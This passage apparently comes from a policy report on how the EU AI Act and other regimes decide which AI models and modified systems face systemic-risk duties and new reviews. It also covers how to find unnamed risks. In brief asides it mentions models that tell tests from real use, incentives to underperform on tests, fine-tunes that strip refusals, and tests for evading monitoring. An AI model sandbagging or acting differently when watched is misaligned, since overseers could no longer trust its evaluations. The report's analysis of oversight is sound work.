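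Asset gains require something that the developer and its testers do not have, such as classified data on weapons or undisclosed software flaws. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that these gains are hard to estimate from outside. They cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. On a task where that held, a model trained with 10²³ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁶.

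These gains can fall outside both of the AI Act's tracks, because the compute threshold covers only models and Annex III does not list finding software flaws as a use. A company that builds a powerful hacking agent on someone else's model may therefore add substantial dangerous ability without triggering either track.

Goemans and colleagues want to keep rules for models and add rules for the systems built on them, the organisations that provide them, agents and cloud services. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if the builders of such systems shared the responsibility. But their proposals would also bind developers as organisations, and the examples of improvements that need few resources do not depend on who collected them.

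### Testing for ability

If compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, a regulator could test the model. The AI Act's underlying criterion for systemic risk is already "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them.

A test-based trigger needs a way to turn many results into a decision. One study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes principal components analysis, a statistical method that looks for the few underlying dimensions along which scores on many benchmarks rise and fall together. A regulator could then rank models on general ability without depending on any single test. But a general score can obscure specialized ability, such as extensive knowledge of pathogens in an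 otherwise mediocre model.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers compare pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token after the first stage of training. This measure falls between compute and ability. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki intended it for setting common limits that developers would not cross until they could monitor their models well enough, but a law could use the same measure to put models into a category. Unlike a benchmark, pretraining loss remains informative when models start getting every question right.

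Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve along with objections to using it as a limit. The most serious is that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks:

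| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scored 12 points higher. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens and which data it uses, so two companies' figures are hard to compare. Loss may well still be useful inside a laboratory, but it would be a poor legal trigger on its own. Kaplan would rather combine several checks, including capability benchmarks on the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company.

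Testing the finished model also has problems. The tests come after the developer has paid for training, so nobody can be sure of a model's category while planning it. If a good score brings new duties, developers have a reason to let a model do badly, and Bengio and colleagues' warning that models can tell tests from real use also applies. Scaffolding and extra inference can change what a model can do, which makes it even harder to assign the model a single level of ability. Goemans and colleagues report that developers are starting to ask a narrower question, which is what someone with a given budget could get out of the model in a given time. A law could adopt that as its standard, although somebody would have to choose the budget.

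### A trigger for ability and another for harm

A model's general ability does not always match the risk it poses. Vanschoren (2025) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* that a model with unremarkable general scores may still help someone attack a computer network. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, proposes two triggers for the systemic-risk category, one based on capability benchmarks and one on safety benchmarks, which test whether a model produces harmful outputs or behaves dangerously. The proposal comes from an outside expert and does not represent the Commission's position.

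Because safety testing is expensive, Vanschoren proposes two tiers. Every general-purpose model would first take fairly cheap capability tests and quick checks for manipulation and loss of control. Models that score below a minimum and show no warning signs would generally need no further testing. Models above the minimum, and weaker ones meant for sensitive fields such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, would go on to detailed tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Experts from several disciplines would set the minimum score together, and Vanschoren suggests updating the tests about every six months.

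The first tier saves work, but it can miss the models that the safety trigger is supposed to find. For example, a small model might have weak general scores but unusual knowledge of pathogens. If its developer does not offer it for a sensitive field, and it shows no sign of manipulation or loss of control, its evaluation ends after the first tier and nobody tests what it knows about pathogens. The exception for sensitive fields also makes the category depend on intended purpose again, which lets the provider change the result by describing the product differently. Adding a short biology and cybersecurity test to the first tier would close much of this gap, and would probably take little work compared with the full evaluation.

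It is also unclear how the two results should combine. Vanschoren describes classifying models on a "combination" of capability and harmful tendencies. If a model had to score high on both, a very capable one could leave the category by learning to refuse the test questions, even though a user who got around the refusals would still have all its abilities. Letting either result put a model in the category avoids this problem, but it brings in more models, and the safety tests may not be good enough yet to decide a model's category on their own. Vanschoren considers the cybersecurity tests fairly mature and those for manipulation and loss of control to be at an early stage. One manipulation test has an AI try to persuade another AI to hand over money, which is quite different from influencing voters.

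The results make safety benchmarks worth pursuing as a way to categorise models. Many models fail more than 10 per cent of the time on AILuminate, a set of tests covering 12 kinds of hazard, and neither a compute total nor a general ability score would reveal this weakness. For now, safety benchmarks seem better suited to adding models to a category than to exempting capable ones from it.

### Users and company size

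A flaw that causes little harm in any one conversation can add up to serious harm when millions of people use the same model. Relins and Birks feared this kind of accumulated harm from police drafting tools, and neither compute nor ability measures it. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another Joint Research Centre study, which recommends treating the number of users as a key indicator of systemic risk. The number of users is already one of the criteria for designation in the AI Act's Annex XIII, under which a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

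A provider can count its own accounts, but it may not know how many people use its model through other companies' products. If it publishes the weights for download, nobody can make a reliable count. The number of users also gives no early warning, because people already depend on a model by the time it has enough users to qualify. Nor does it reflect the harm a few users could do, since a group planning a biological attack would add only one account. The number of users is therefore best used to trigger duties that concern widespread effects, such as monitoring for bias or common errors, and should not affect whether a developer tests for dangerous abilities before release.

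Company size is even less informative about a particular model, but it is a good guide to who can afford to comply. SB 53 uses it this way, combining the compute threshold with a $500 million revenue test that includes affiliates, so that a large company cannot escape the rules by training its models in a subsidiary. The revenue test misses small laboratories that have a strong model but hardly any sales. Efficiency gains widen this gap by making strong models cheaper to train.

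Adding a company-size condition could settle much of the dispute over the 10²⁵ compute line. McCandlish describes Anthropic's lower line as one for large developers, whereas Sacks worries about start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the federal bill Anthropic drafted would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If a bill exempted companies below a fixed revenue from the expensive duties, lowering the compute line would cost them little. Lawmakers might still want every developer above the line to run a basic set of tests for dangerous abilities, which a start-up that can spend $14 million on training can probably afford.

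### Designation, and compute as a first filter

The Act provides ways to correct the classification when the compute threshold puts a model in the wrong category. Under Article 52, a provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Under Annex XIII, the Commission must consider criteria including the model's size, training data, compute, test results and users. A provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation.

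When the Commission designates a model individually, it can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as a new scaffold that makes an old model dangerous. But officials must first notice the model and then gather enough evidence to withstand a legal challenge, and by then people may have been using it for months. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model below the compute threshold, which is still 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when technological developments make this necessary.

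Critics object to relying so heavily on a single number. CERRE (2025), a think tank on European regulation, calls the Act's compute thresholds one-dimensional and regards them as a shift away from technologically neutral law, which does not favour one technical method over another. Compute thresholds are not neutral in this sense because they favour methods that use fewer operations.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the best defence of using training compute, which is that regulators need it only to choose which models to examine more closely. Training compute correlates with ability and risk, outsiders can verify it, and it is known early. A regulator with thirty staff cannot run weeks of tests on every model that appears on a download site, but it can require a compute figure for each one and start with the largest. On this argument, the correlation does not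 have to be perfect, as long as somebody examines the selected models and regulators can still designate those the threshold misses.

The defence is convincing if the threshold serves as a filter, and the law should treat it as one. Setting the threshold too high is also a worse mistake than setting it too low. If it is too low, officials and companies spend time on ageing models, which a short capability test could then release from the heavier duties. If it is too high, a dangerous model can reach the public without anyone outside the company having had a reason to examine it. Since most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶, the EU would do better to keep 10²⁵ for now and use testing to reduce the number of models subject to the heavier duties.

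## Deciding when a changed model needs a new review

A single review before sale suits a product that stays the same afterwards, such as a kettle, but an AI product can change the day after its review. Its developer may retrain it or fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller, specialised dataset). The developer may also change it without any training, by connecting it to new tools or rewriting the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

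Regulators need a rule for which changes to a model require a new review. Requiring a full review after every change would discourage developers from fixing faults, but if regulators never required another review, the original one would soon cover only a version that nobody uses any more.

Suppose a software firm licenses a chat assistant built on a model with 200 billion active parameters, which took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The firm fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of emergency-department notes and sells the result to hospitals. Patients type in their symptoms, and the tool suggests how soon a clinician should see them. Over the next year the firm retrains the tool every month, raises the score at which the tool labels a patient urgent, and starts offering it for children as well as adults.

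### Substantial modification

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. The July 2026 amendment did not change this definition. The idea comes from EU product safety law. Commission guidance on that law lets manufacturers skip tests on anything the change does not affect, so a second assessment can be much cheaper than the first.

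Whether an update needs a new assessment therefore depends heavily on what the provider wrote in the original one. If the triage firm described monthly retraining there and set limits on how far performance could move, it can retrain every month without a new assessment. If it did not, it has to judge each update separately. This gives providers a reason to describe future changes as broadly as they can.

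CERRE considers several hypothetical changes to a recruitment system, most of which are hard to classify. A retailer might extend the system from entry-level jobs to all its jobs, or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one. The retailer might also lower the shortlist cut-off through a settings page that the vendor provides. This would alter who gets an interview without changing the code or training data. The triage firm's new cut-off for "urgent" is the same sort of change, and a patient having a heart attack could score just below it.

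It can even be unclear whether a model has changed. Developers often test an update by sending some users to the new version and comparing the results. A regulator could treat this as research, which the Act largely exempts before a product goes on sale, or as the release of a modified system. The Act sets out a procedure for testing high-risk systems in real conditions, but appears to have none for general-purpose models.

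The definition works worst when a change to one vendor's product affects another vendor's product. In another of CERRE's cases, a hospital uses one system to score patients' risk before surgery and a second vendor's system to monitor them on the ward afterwards. The ward system sets looser alarms for patients with low scores. The first vendor then recalibrates its scores on newer data, as its assessment allows, and they become more accurate for elderly patients. But the second vendor tested its alarms with the old scores, so the alarms may now work less well, even though the ward system has not changed and neither vendor has made a substantial modification.

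CERRE recommends that the Commission publish examples of changes that do and do not count, as European medical device regulators already have. CERRE would normally exempt routine updates. Its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are among those that supported the research series or gave it input, would presumably welcome that exemption. The request for examples still seems right, because a firm and its regulator could currently read the same definition and disagree in good faith about the cut-off.

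### A new purpose can make a new provider

The triage firm had duties before it changed anything in its own product. Emergency patient triage is on the Annex III list, so the firm became the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25 when it gave a general assistant that purpose. It would have the same duties whatever the size of the fine-tune, even if it had only written new instructions for the assistant.

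It then has to document a system whose main component another company built. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the official text of the July amendment, now lists what the original provider must give the new one, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. But the original provider has no such duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusions that keep an assistant's developer out of the high-risk category may therefore also exempt it from helping firms that ignore those exclusions.

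Another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, and it contains no such exemption. CERRE pointed out this mismatch before the amendment passed, and it remains in the final text. The triage firm could argue that the developer is a supplier and must cooperate, while the developer could answer that it had forbidden that use.

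A purpose can also change without anyone deciding to change it. CERRE imagines a company that gives all its staff a general assistant. Personnel staff use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask for tables comparing the candidates. No single request clearly turns the company into the provider of a recruitment system. If the first CV summary were enough to do so, many ordinary employers would become providers. Nobody assessed the assistant for a particular purpose, so there is also no earlier assessment to compare the new use with.

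### One third of the original compute

The rules for models are separate from those for systems. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider does to its own model after the main training run starts, including changes after release, as part of the same model's life. On that reading, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, which the company withdrew within days, did not create a new model. The provider of a model with systemic risk must instead assess the model's risks continuously.

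Other companies that modify the model become providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission uses training compute:

*C*(modification) > ⅓ × *C*(original)

The threshold for the model in the example is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The firm's fine-tune took about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁸ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so it would have to use 50,000 times as much compute to reach the threshold. On chips like those in the earlier examples, at $2 an hour, the fine-tune costs less than $200, while reaching the threshold would cost about $8 million.

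The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same dataset takes more compute, so a fixed number would have been stricter for people who modify large models. The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk. A company that crosses the threshold by modifying an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company takes on the full duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

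A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute uses a substitute threshold. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Oddly, a company that used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify the example model would become a provider if it did not know the original figure, but not if it did.

The more serious weakness is that a modification far below the threshold can change a model a great deal, as suggested by the gains from specialised data that Goemans and colleagues described. A cheap fine-tune can also train a model to answer requests its developer had taught it to refuse. The guidelines call the one-third figure "indicative", so the Commission can still act on a small modification with a large effect. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the same figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and a modifier who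 relied on that could fairly complain if officials later applied a different condition.

Adding up repeated modifications would make little difference. The triage firm could run its fine-tune every day for 136 years and still be below the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications may reach the threshold today and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. The rule is a reasonable way to spare small companies the paperwork required of model providers, but it should not determine whether anyone tests a modified model for danger.

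### Trigger points in the Code of Practice

Developers of models with systemic risk can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the voluntary route to compliance. The Code's safety chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out two levels of reassessment. Developers run lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that they define and justify in advance, such as a date, an amount of training compute, a wider group of users, more computation per answer or access to a new tool. If the results, user monitoring or incident reports give cause for concern, the developer tests more deeply or repeats the full risk assessment.

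Developers must carry out a full assessment before release and again whenever the Code's conditions for updating the model report are met. In this report, the developer tells the AI Office what the risks are and how it has dealt with them. A related rule requires developers to re-examine their whole safety framework at least every 12 months. They must do so sooner after events the drafters considered important, such as a material change in a model's capabilities or tendencies, a loss of effectiveness in safeguards, or a serious incident or near miss involving the company's own models or similar ones.

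The Code also reduces the work required for models that resemble each other. A developer need not repeat any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, a developer can write one report for several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. A developer can also skip the Code's security measures for a model less capable than one already available for download, since there would be little to gain from stealing it.

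Unlike the one-third rule, these trigger points can detect changes that involve no training, but they depend on which tests the developer chooses. If the automatic tests cover only hacking and biology, an update that makes the model more manipulative could pass them all, and the developer would learn of the problem only from users. Letting developers reuse test results for similar models carries a related risk. After a series of updates, the latest model may no longer resemble the one tested, and the developer may not notice.

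The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so it does not cover the triage firm. Those providers should consider how others might build on their models, but they will probably never see the hospital notes.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers seek approval for a device and future changes to it at the same time. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022. Under the current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer's plan should describe the changes, explain how they will be made and tested, and assess their impact. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission.

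The December 2024 version of the FDA's guidance recommends that a manufacturer's plan cover a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and tuning the device for a group of patients within the population it already serves. For each change, the manufacturer states in advance what data it will use, how it will retrain, which results count as a pass and how it will tell users. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it must record the failure and leave the change out. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

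The triage firm could include its monthly retraining in such a plan, and perhaps the new cut-off. Every change must stay within the device's intended use, so extending the tool to children would almost certainly need a new submission if the FDA had authorised it only for adults.

All this is still hypothetical for a tool like the firm's. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* found that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and took comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to anything.

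It is still unclear what happens when a developer changes the model underlying a medical device and the device manufacturer has no say. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options under consideration range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. A note seems too weak a safeguard for a triage tool, because every answer the tool gives depends on the model. Authorisation would be safer, but it only works if the developer keeps the old version running while the FDA decides.

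Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change prompts new testing after release, but a generative device's performance can drift without any distinct change. The discussion paper's suggestions include periodic benchmark tests and having clinicians review a sample of the device's answers. Both would run on a schedule, so they would not depend on anyone noticing a change first.

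### The triage assistant under each rule

The outcomes differ widely for the same product. The AI Act column is a forecast because the high-risk duties do not apply yet, and the FDA column assumes the agency would authorise such a tool.

| Change | AI Act's high-risk rules | One-third rule | Code of Practice | FDA change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm fine-tunes the assistant and sells it for triage | The firm becomes the provider and needs a full assessment | Far below the threshold | No duty for the firm | The device needs authorisation first |
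| The firm retrains it monthly on similar notes | No new assessment if the first one planned for this | Far below the threshold | No duty for the firm | Allowed if the plan includes it and the tests succeed |
| The firm raises the score for "urgent" | Unclear | No training involved | No duty for the firm | Probably a new submission, unless the plan includes it |
| The firm offers it for children | Unclear, because the listed use is the same | No training involved | No duty for the firm | Almost certainly a new submission |
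| The developer replaces the underlying model | Depends on what the first assessment foresaw | Does not cover developers' own changes | The developer assesses the new model | Undecided |

The FDA's approach gives the firm the clearest answers, largely because someone has to write down the permitted changes and the pass marks before the first sale. That is possible for a triage tool, but it would be much harder for the general assistant the tool is built on.

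### Updates that add up

A firm that judges each update separately can miss a slow decline. Suppose the triage tool fails to flag 4 per cent of urgent patients when it goes on sale, and the firm accepts any update that raises this figure by no more than half a percentage point. After twelve monthly updates the tool could be missing 10 per cent, although every update passed. If the firm also compared each version with the original and allowed a total increase of one point, the third half-point increase would fail.

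The FDA recommends comparing a changed device with both the original and the latest version, and considering the combined effect of all the planned changes. For the AI Act, CERRE suggests that the Commission consider periodically checking whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification. CERRE worries about the cost, but comparing two versions on the same cases costs much less than a new conformity assessment. The check would also stop a provider from avoiding review by splitting one large change into ten small ones.

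A hospital could test for changes itself without waiting for the Commission. It could keep 500 closed cases with known outcomes, withhold them from the firm to prevent training on them, and run them through the tool every month, even when no one has announced an update. This would reveal a general decline in performance, and often an unannounced change by the model's developer. It would be much less likely to catch rare errors. If a new version mishandled one patient in a thousand, a set of 500 cases would have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no such patient.

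## Looking for risks that no category names yet

A hospital that runs 500 old cases through its triage tool every month can spot wrong urgency ratings because it knows what a wrong rating looks like. The same test would not reveal that patients had begun asking the tool whether to stop their medication. To find a harm like that, somebody has to search without defining it in advance.

### Checking against a catalogue

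The cheapest way to start is with a list of risks that other people have already thought of. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose compilers collect risks from published frameworks. They label each one by cause (human or AI, deliberate or accidental, before or after release) and by subject. For the subjects they began with six groups devised at DeepMind and added a seventh, for failures and limitations of AI systems. The seven groups now contain 24 narrower types. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, used a version with 967 risks from 43 frameworks. By late 2026 the repository drew on 74 frameworks and had 1,725 risks, according to Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*

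A reviewer of the triage tool could go through the 24 types and ask how the tool might cause each one. This would take an afternoon and guard against missing something obvious, such as privacy, but it will not reveal a harm that no publication has described. The number of entries on a subject mostly reflects how much people have written about it, so it is a poor guide to how likely the harm is.

Developers' own lists are much thinner. Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe models on the Hugging Face platform, as they stood in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85 per cent of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the template blank. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 2,863 risks. A firm that builds on a downloaded model usually learns little about its risks from the card.

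### Comparing predicted risks with recorded incidents

Rao and colleagues then compared both sets of predictions with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which volunteer editors maintain using media reports. Developers wrote mostly about technical problems such as bias and model limitations, which account for over half of the recorded harms. Researchers focused on governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15 per cent of incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both groups neglected. Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms are hard to foresee because they depend on what people decide to do with a model.

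The method may exaggerate that last result. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the incidents into categories. When they tested it on the MIT repository, its labels matched the human ones 83 per cent of the time, and in many of the mismatches it had chosen malicious use or misinformation where people had chosen another category. Rao and colleagues attribute much of this to overlap between the categories. Still, if GPT-4o sorted the incidents the same way, those two categories will look larger than they are.

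Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents to the risk sections of US securities filings, where companies disclose risks to investors. They found 1,901 incidents where the company had filed both before and after. In half of these, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next filing. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, but in only 2 per cent of harms to things like the information ecosystem or democratic processes. For example, they count the risk as covered when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but as missed when a change to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60 to 80 per cent.

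This result may overstate how often companies failed to foresee harms, because they have to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important. A company may have foreseen a harm and judged that it would not cost much. The result also depends on how finely the researchers divide the risks. The share of missed incidents falls to 42 per cent if they use seven broad domains instead of 24 types, and to 26 per cent if they count a mention of any AI harm. There is stronger evidence that companies seldom learned from the incidents. In 1,049 of them, the company had not previously disclosed the relevant risk type, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of these cases, or about 9 per cent.

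Incident records are a skewed sample. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) lists reporting bias among their main limitations, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes AI harms as systemically underreported. The records also tend to miss slow damage to society, which rarely produces an event with a date, and they cannot include catastrophes that have not yet happened. The figure of 15 per cent therefore does not show that researchers worry about the wrong things.

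Both studies sorted incidents into existing types, so neither was likely to discover a new one. A better way to find unnamed risks would be to collect incidents that fit no type well and review them periodically. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor would be a good place to start because, besides 9,218 incidents, it had recorded 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to harm.

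### Tracing how a harm could come about

Engineers in other fields look for unknown dangers by studying how the parts of a system control one another. One such method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT. It suits CERRE's hospital example, in which one vendor's risk scores determine how loosely a second vendor's ward monitor sets its alarms. An analyst would work through four steps:

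1. Name the loss to avoid and the condition that leads to it. A patient could die because no alarm sounds while their condition worsens.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The scoring system informs the monitor, the monitor alerts a nurse, and the nurse treats the patient. Each vendor controls its own software.
3. Take each action in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe. It might not happen at all, happen in the wrong circumstances, come too early or too late, or go on for the wrong length of time. A loose alarm setting is unsafe for a patient who is getting worse.
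4. Work out why the unsafe action might occur. The first vendor may have recalibrated its scores, and the diagram has no line that would carry this news to the second vendor.

The analyst has now found a danger that arises while every component works as designed, and has found it before any patient was harmed. A catalogue would probably have offered only a general heading such as "system failure". In 2025, Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument for an AI agent working inside an AI company, and concluded that the method can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss.

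Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that risk lists fail for this reason. In Paz's view, harm often emerges from interactions between models, institutions and incentives, and companies adapt to whatever categories regulators create, so better lists will not help. The paper offers no data. The hospital example supports the point about interactions, but it also suggests that analysts can find some of these harms in advance by mapping the connections, which Paz also recommends.

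Analysts need to be able to diagram a system to use STPA on it. That would be hard for the office assistant described earlier, because the diagram would have to include uses that its customers have not invented yet. The analysis also depends on the losses named at the start. If nobody lists patients stopping their medication as a loss, analysts are unlikely to discover it in the later steps.

### Stories from users and judgements from experts

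The people who will live with a product may know about losses that engineers don't. In scenario writing, researchers ask them for short stories about life with the technology a few years from now, then look for harms in the stories. Kimon Kieslich and colleagues collected stories about personal chatbots from 106 Americans and could compare the fears of different groups. For the triage tool, a hospital might ask patients who speak little English, or people who would enter symptoms for an elderly parent in their care.

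A good story describes the circumstances of a harm, which a tester can then reproduce, but it doesn't show how often the harm will occur. Writers also tend to draw on what they have read or seen, and they cannot describe a harm that its victims never notice, such as a small bias in a score.

Expert surveys are better for judging technical dangers, but they often cover only risks that somebody has already found. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reports a survey of 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure and discrimination. They rated 27 safety measures against four kinds of systemic risk and considered a wide range of the measures effective and feasible. The results help someone choosing safeguards, but a survey of this design gives experts no obvious place to raise a fifth risk. An organiser who wants to find new risks should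 ask an open question before showing the experts a list.

Open-ended questions can produce candidates for new risk categories. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Transformer in February 2026 that issues of power get less attention than they deserve. Companies might use AI to create or preserve monopolies, and politicians might use it to strengthen their hold on power against opponents. This is one researcher's opinion, and turning it into a category would require specifying much more exactly how the harm would happen and what a developer could measure.

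### Testing without a target

In red-teaming, testers try to make a model misbehave. They usually have a target, such as getting the model to give instructions for a weapon. In open-ended red-teaming, they instead explore the model and record whatever seems odd. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, includes open-ended red-teaming in a sample safety framework for developers as a way to discover unexpected behaviour.

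In tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other with little instruction, and the conversations repeatedly drifted towards spiritual and mystical themes. Nobody had trained the model to do this, and no test for a named danger would have covered it. The behaviour seems harmless, but the same kind of open-ended testing could reveal a harmful one.

Testers will miss behaviour that develops only over months of use, and they may miss behaviour that a model shows only when it does not appear to be under test. They will also miss most things that are rare. If a harm occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance *P* of seeing it at least once in *n* tests is:

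*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose the harm occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations and the testers run 10,000. Then *P*, the chance that the harm appears at all in testing, is about 0.095. Yet in 100 million real conversations it would occur about 1,000 times. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If each of them had only one conversation a week, those systems together would reach 100 million conversations in a day.

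The testers would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing this harm at least once. If they run 10,000 and see nothing, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 3,300, which could still mean up to 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations.

A developer can generate 300,000 test conversations automatically, but a person or another model still has to recognise the harm in them, which is difficult when nobody has yet described it. If the checker notices only half the cases, the chance of a discovery in 10,000 tests drops to about 5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real conversations, but testers are often healthy, well-informed adults at work.

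Knowing where to look helps a great deal. Suppose every case of the harm involves a user in acute distress, and such users account for 1 conversation in 100. Among them the rate is 1 in 1,000, so 3,000 tests that imitate people in distress would give a 95 per cent chance of finding the harm. This is a good reason to collect stories and draw control diagrams before testing begins. Harms that are both rare and scattered will mostly be found after release, through monitoring.

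### The search that the Code of Practice requires

Developers who follow the Code of Practice have to combine several of these methods. Under Commitment 2 of the safety chapter by Samwald and colleagues, they must always include four specified risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
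- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Developers must then look for other risks. They begin by listing possible risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, loss of privacy, non-human welfare and concentration of power. Developers must consider what they know about their own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses, and any relevant information from the AI Office. For background, the Code suggests incident databases, forecasts, expert panels, and interviews or surveys with lay people.

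Next, the developer analyses the nature and possible sources of each candidate risk. A source can be an ability (such as long-range planning), a tendency (such as inventing facts) or a circumstance (such as a large number of users). The developer then decides which candidates count as systemic risks and writes scenarios for how each of these could lead to harm.

Emotional dependence on a chat assistant shows how much discretion developers have in that decision. It fits under public health, where the Code lists public mental health as an example. But to be systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. Companion apps with much weaker models had devoted users years ago, so a developer could reasonably conclude that the risk fails the first condition and drop it. Another developer might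 argue that a more persuasive model with better memory creates a different kind of dependence. The Code's secondary signs of systemic risk support the second view, because they include risks that grow with the number of users and risks that are hard to reverse.

The developer makes this choice and describes its search to the AI Office in the model report. The Code does not expressly require the developer to list the risks it considered and rejected. It should, because the list would take little extra work and would let officials see when several companies had dismissed the same risk.

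The order of the steps is also a weakness. The Code requires open-ended testing, but as part of analysing each risk the developer has already identified. Someone testing a model's hacking skills may well find an unrelated risk, and the Code allows developers to repeat steps. But a developer that works through the commitments in order will do its most exploratory testing after it has drawn up its list of risks.

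### Whether the four named risks crowd out others

Hugging Face objected to the approach in December 2024, when the first draft of the Code named six risks. It argued that the list favoured remote dangers over harms with better evidence, and that developers would spend their effort accordingly. It expected most systemic harm to come from companies using immature AI in important places without meaning any harm. Faulty AI-written code might cause an outage like the one that followed CrowdStrike's failed software update in 2024, or an assistant might wrongly summarise people's histories for officials who decide on their benefits.

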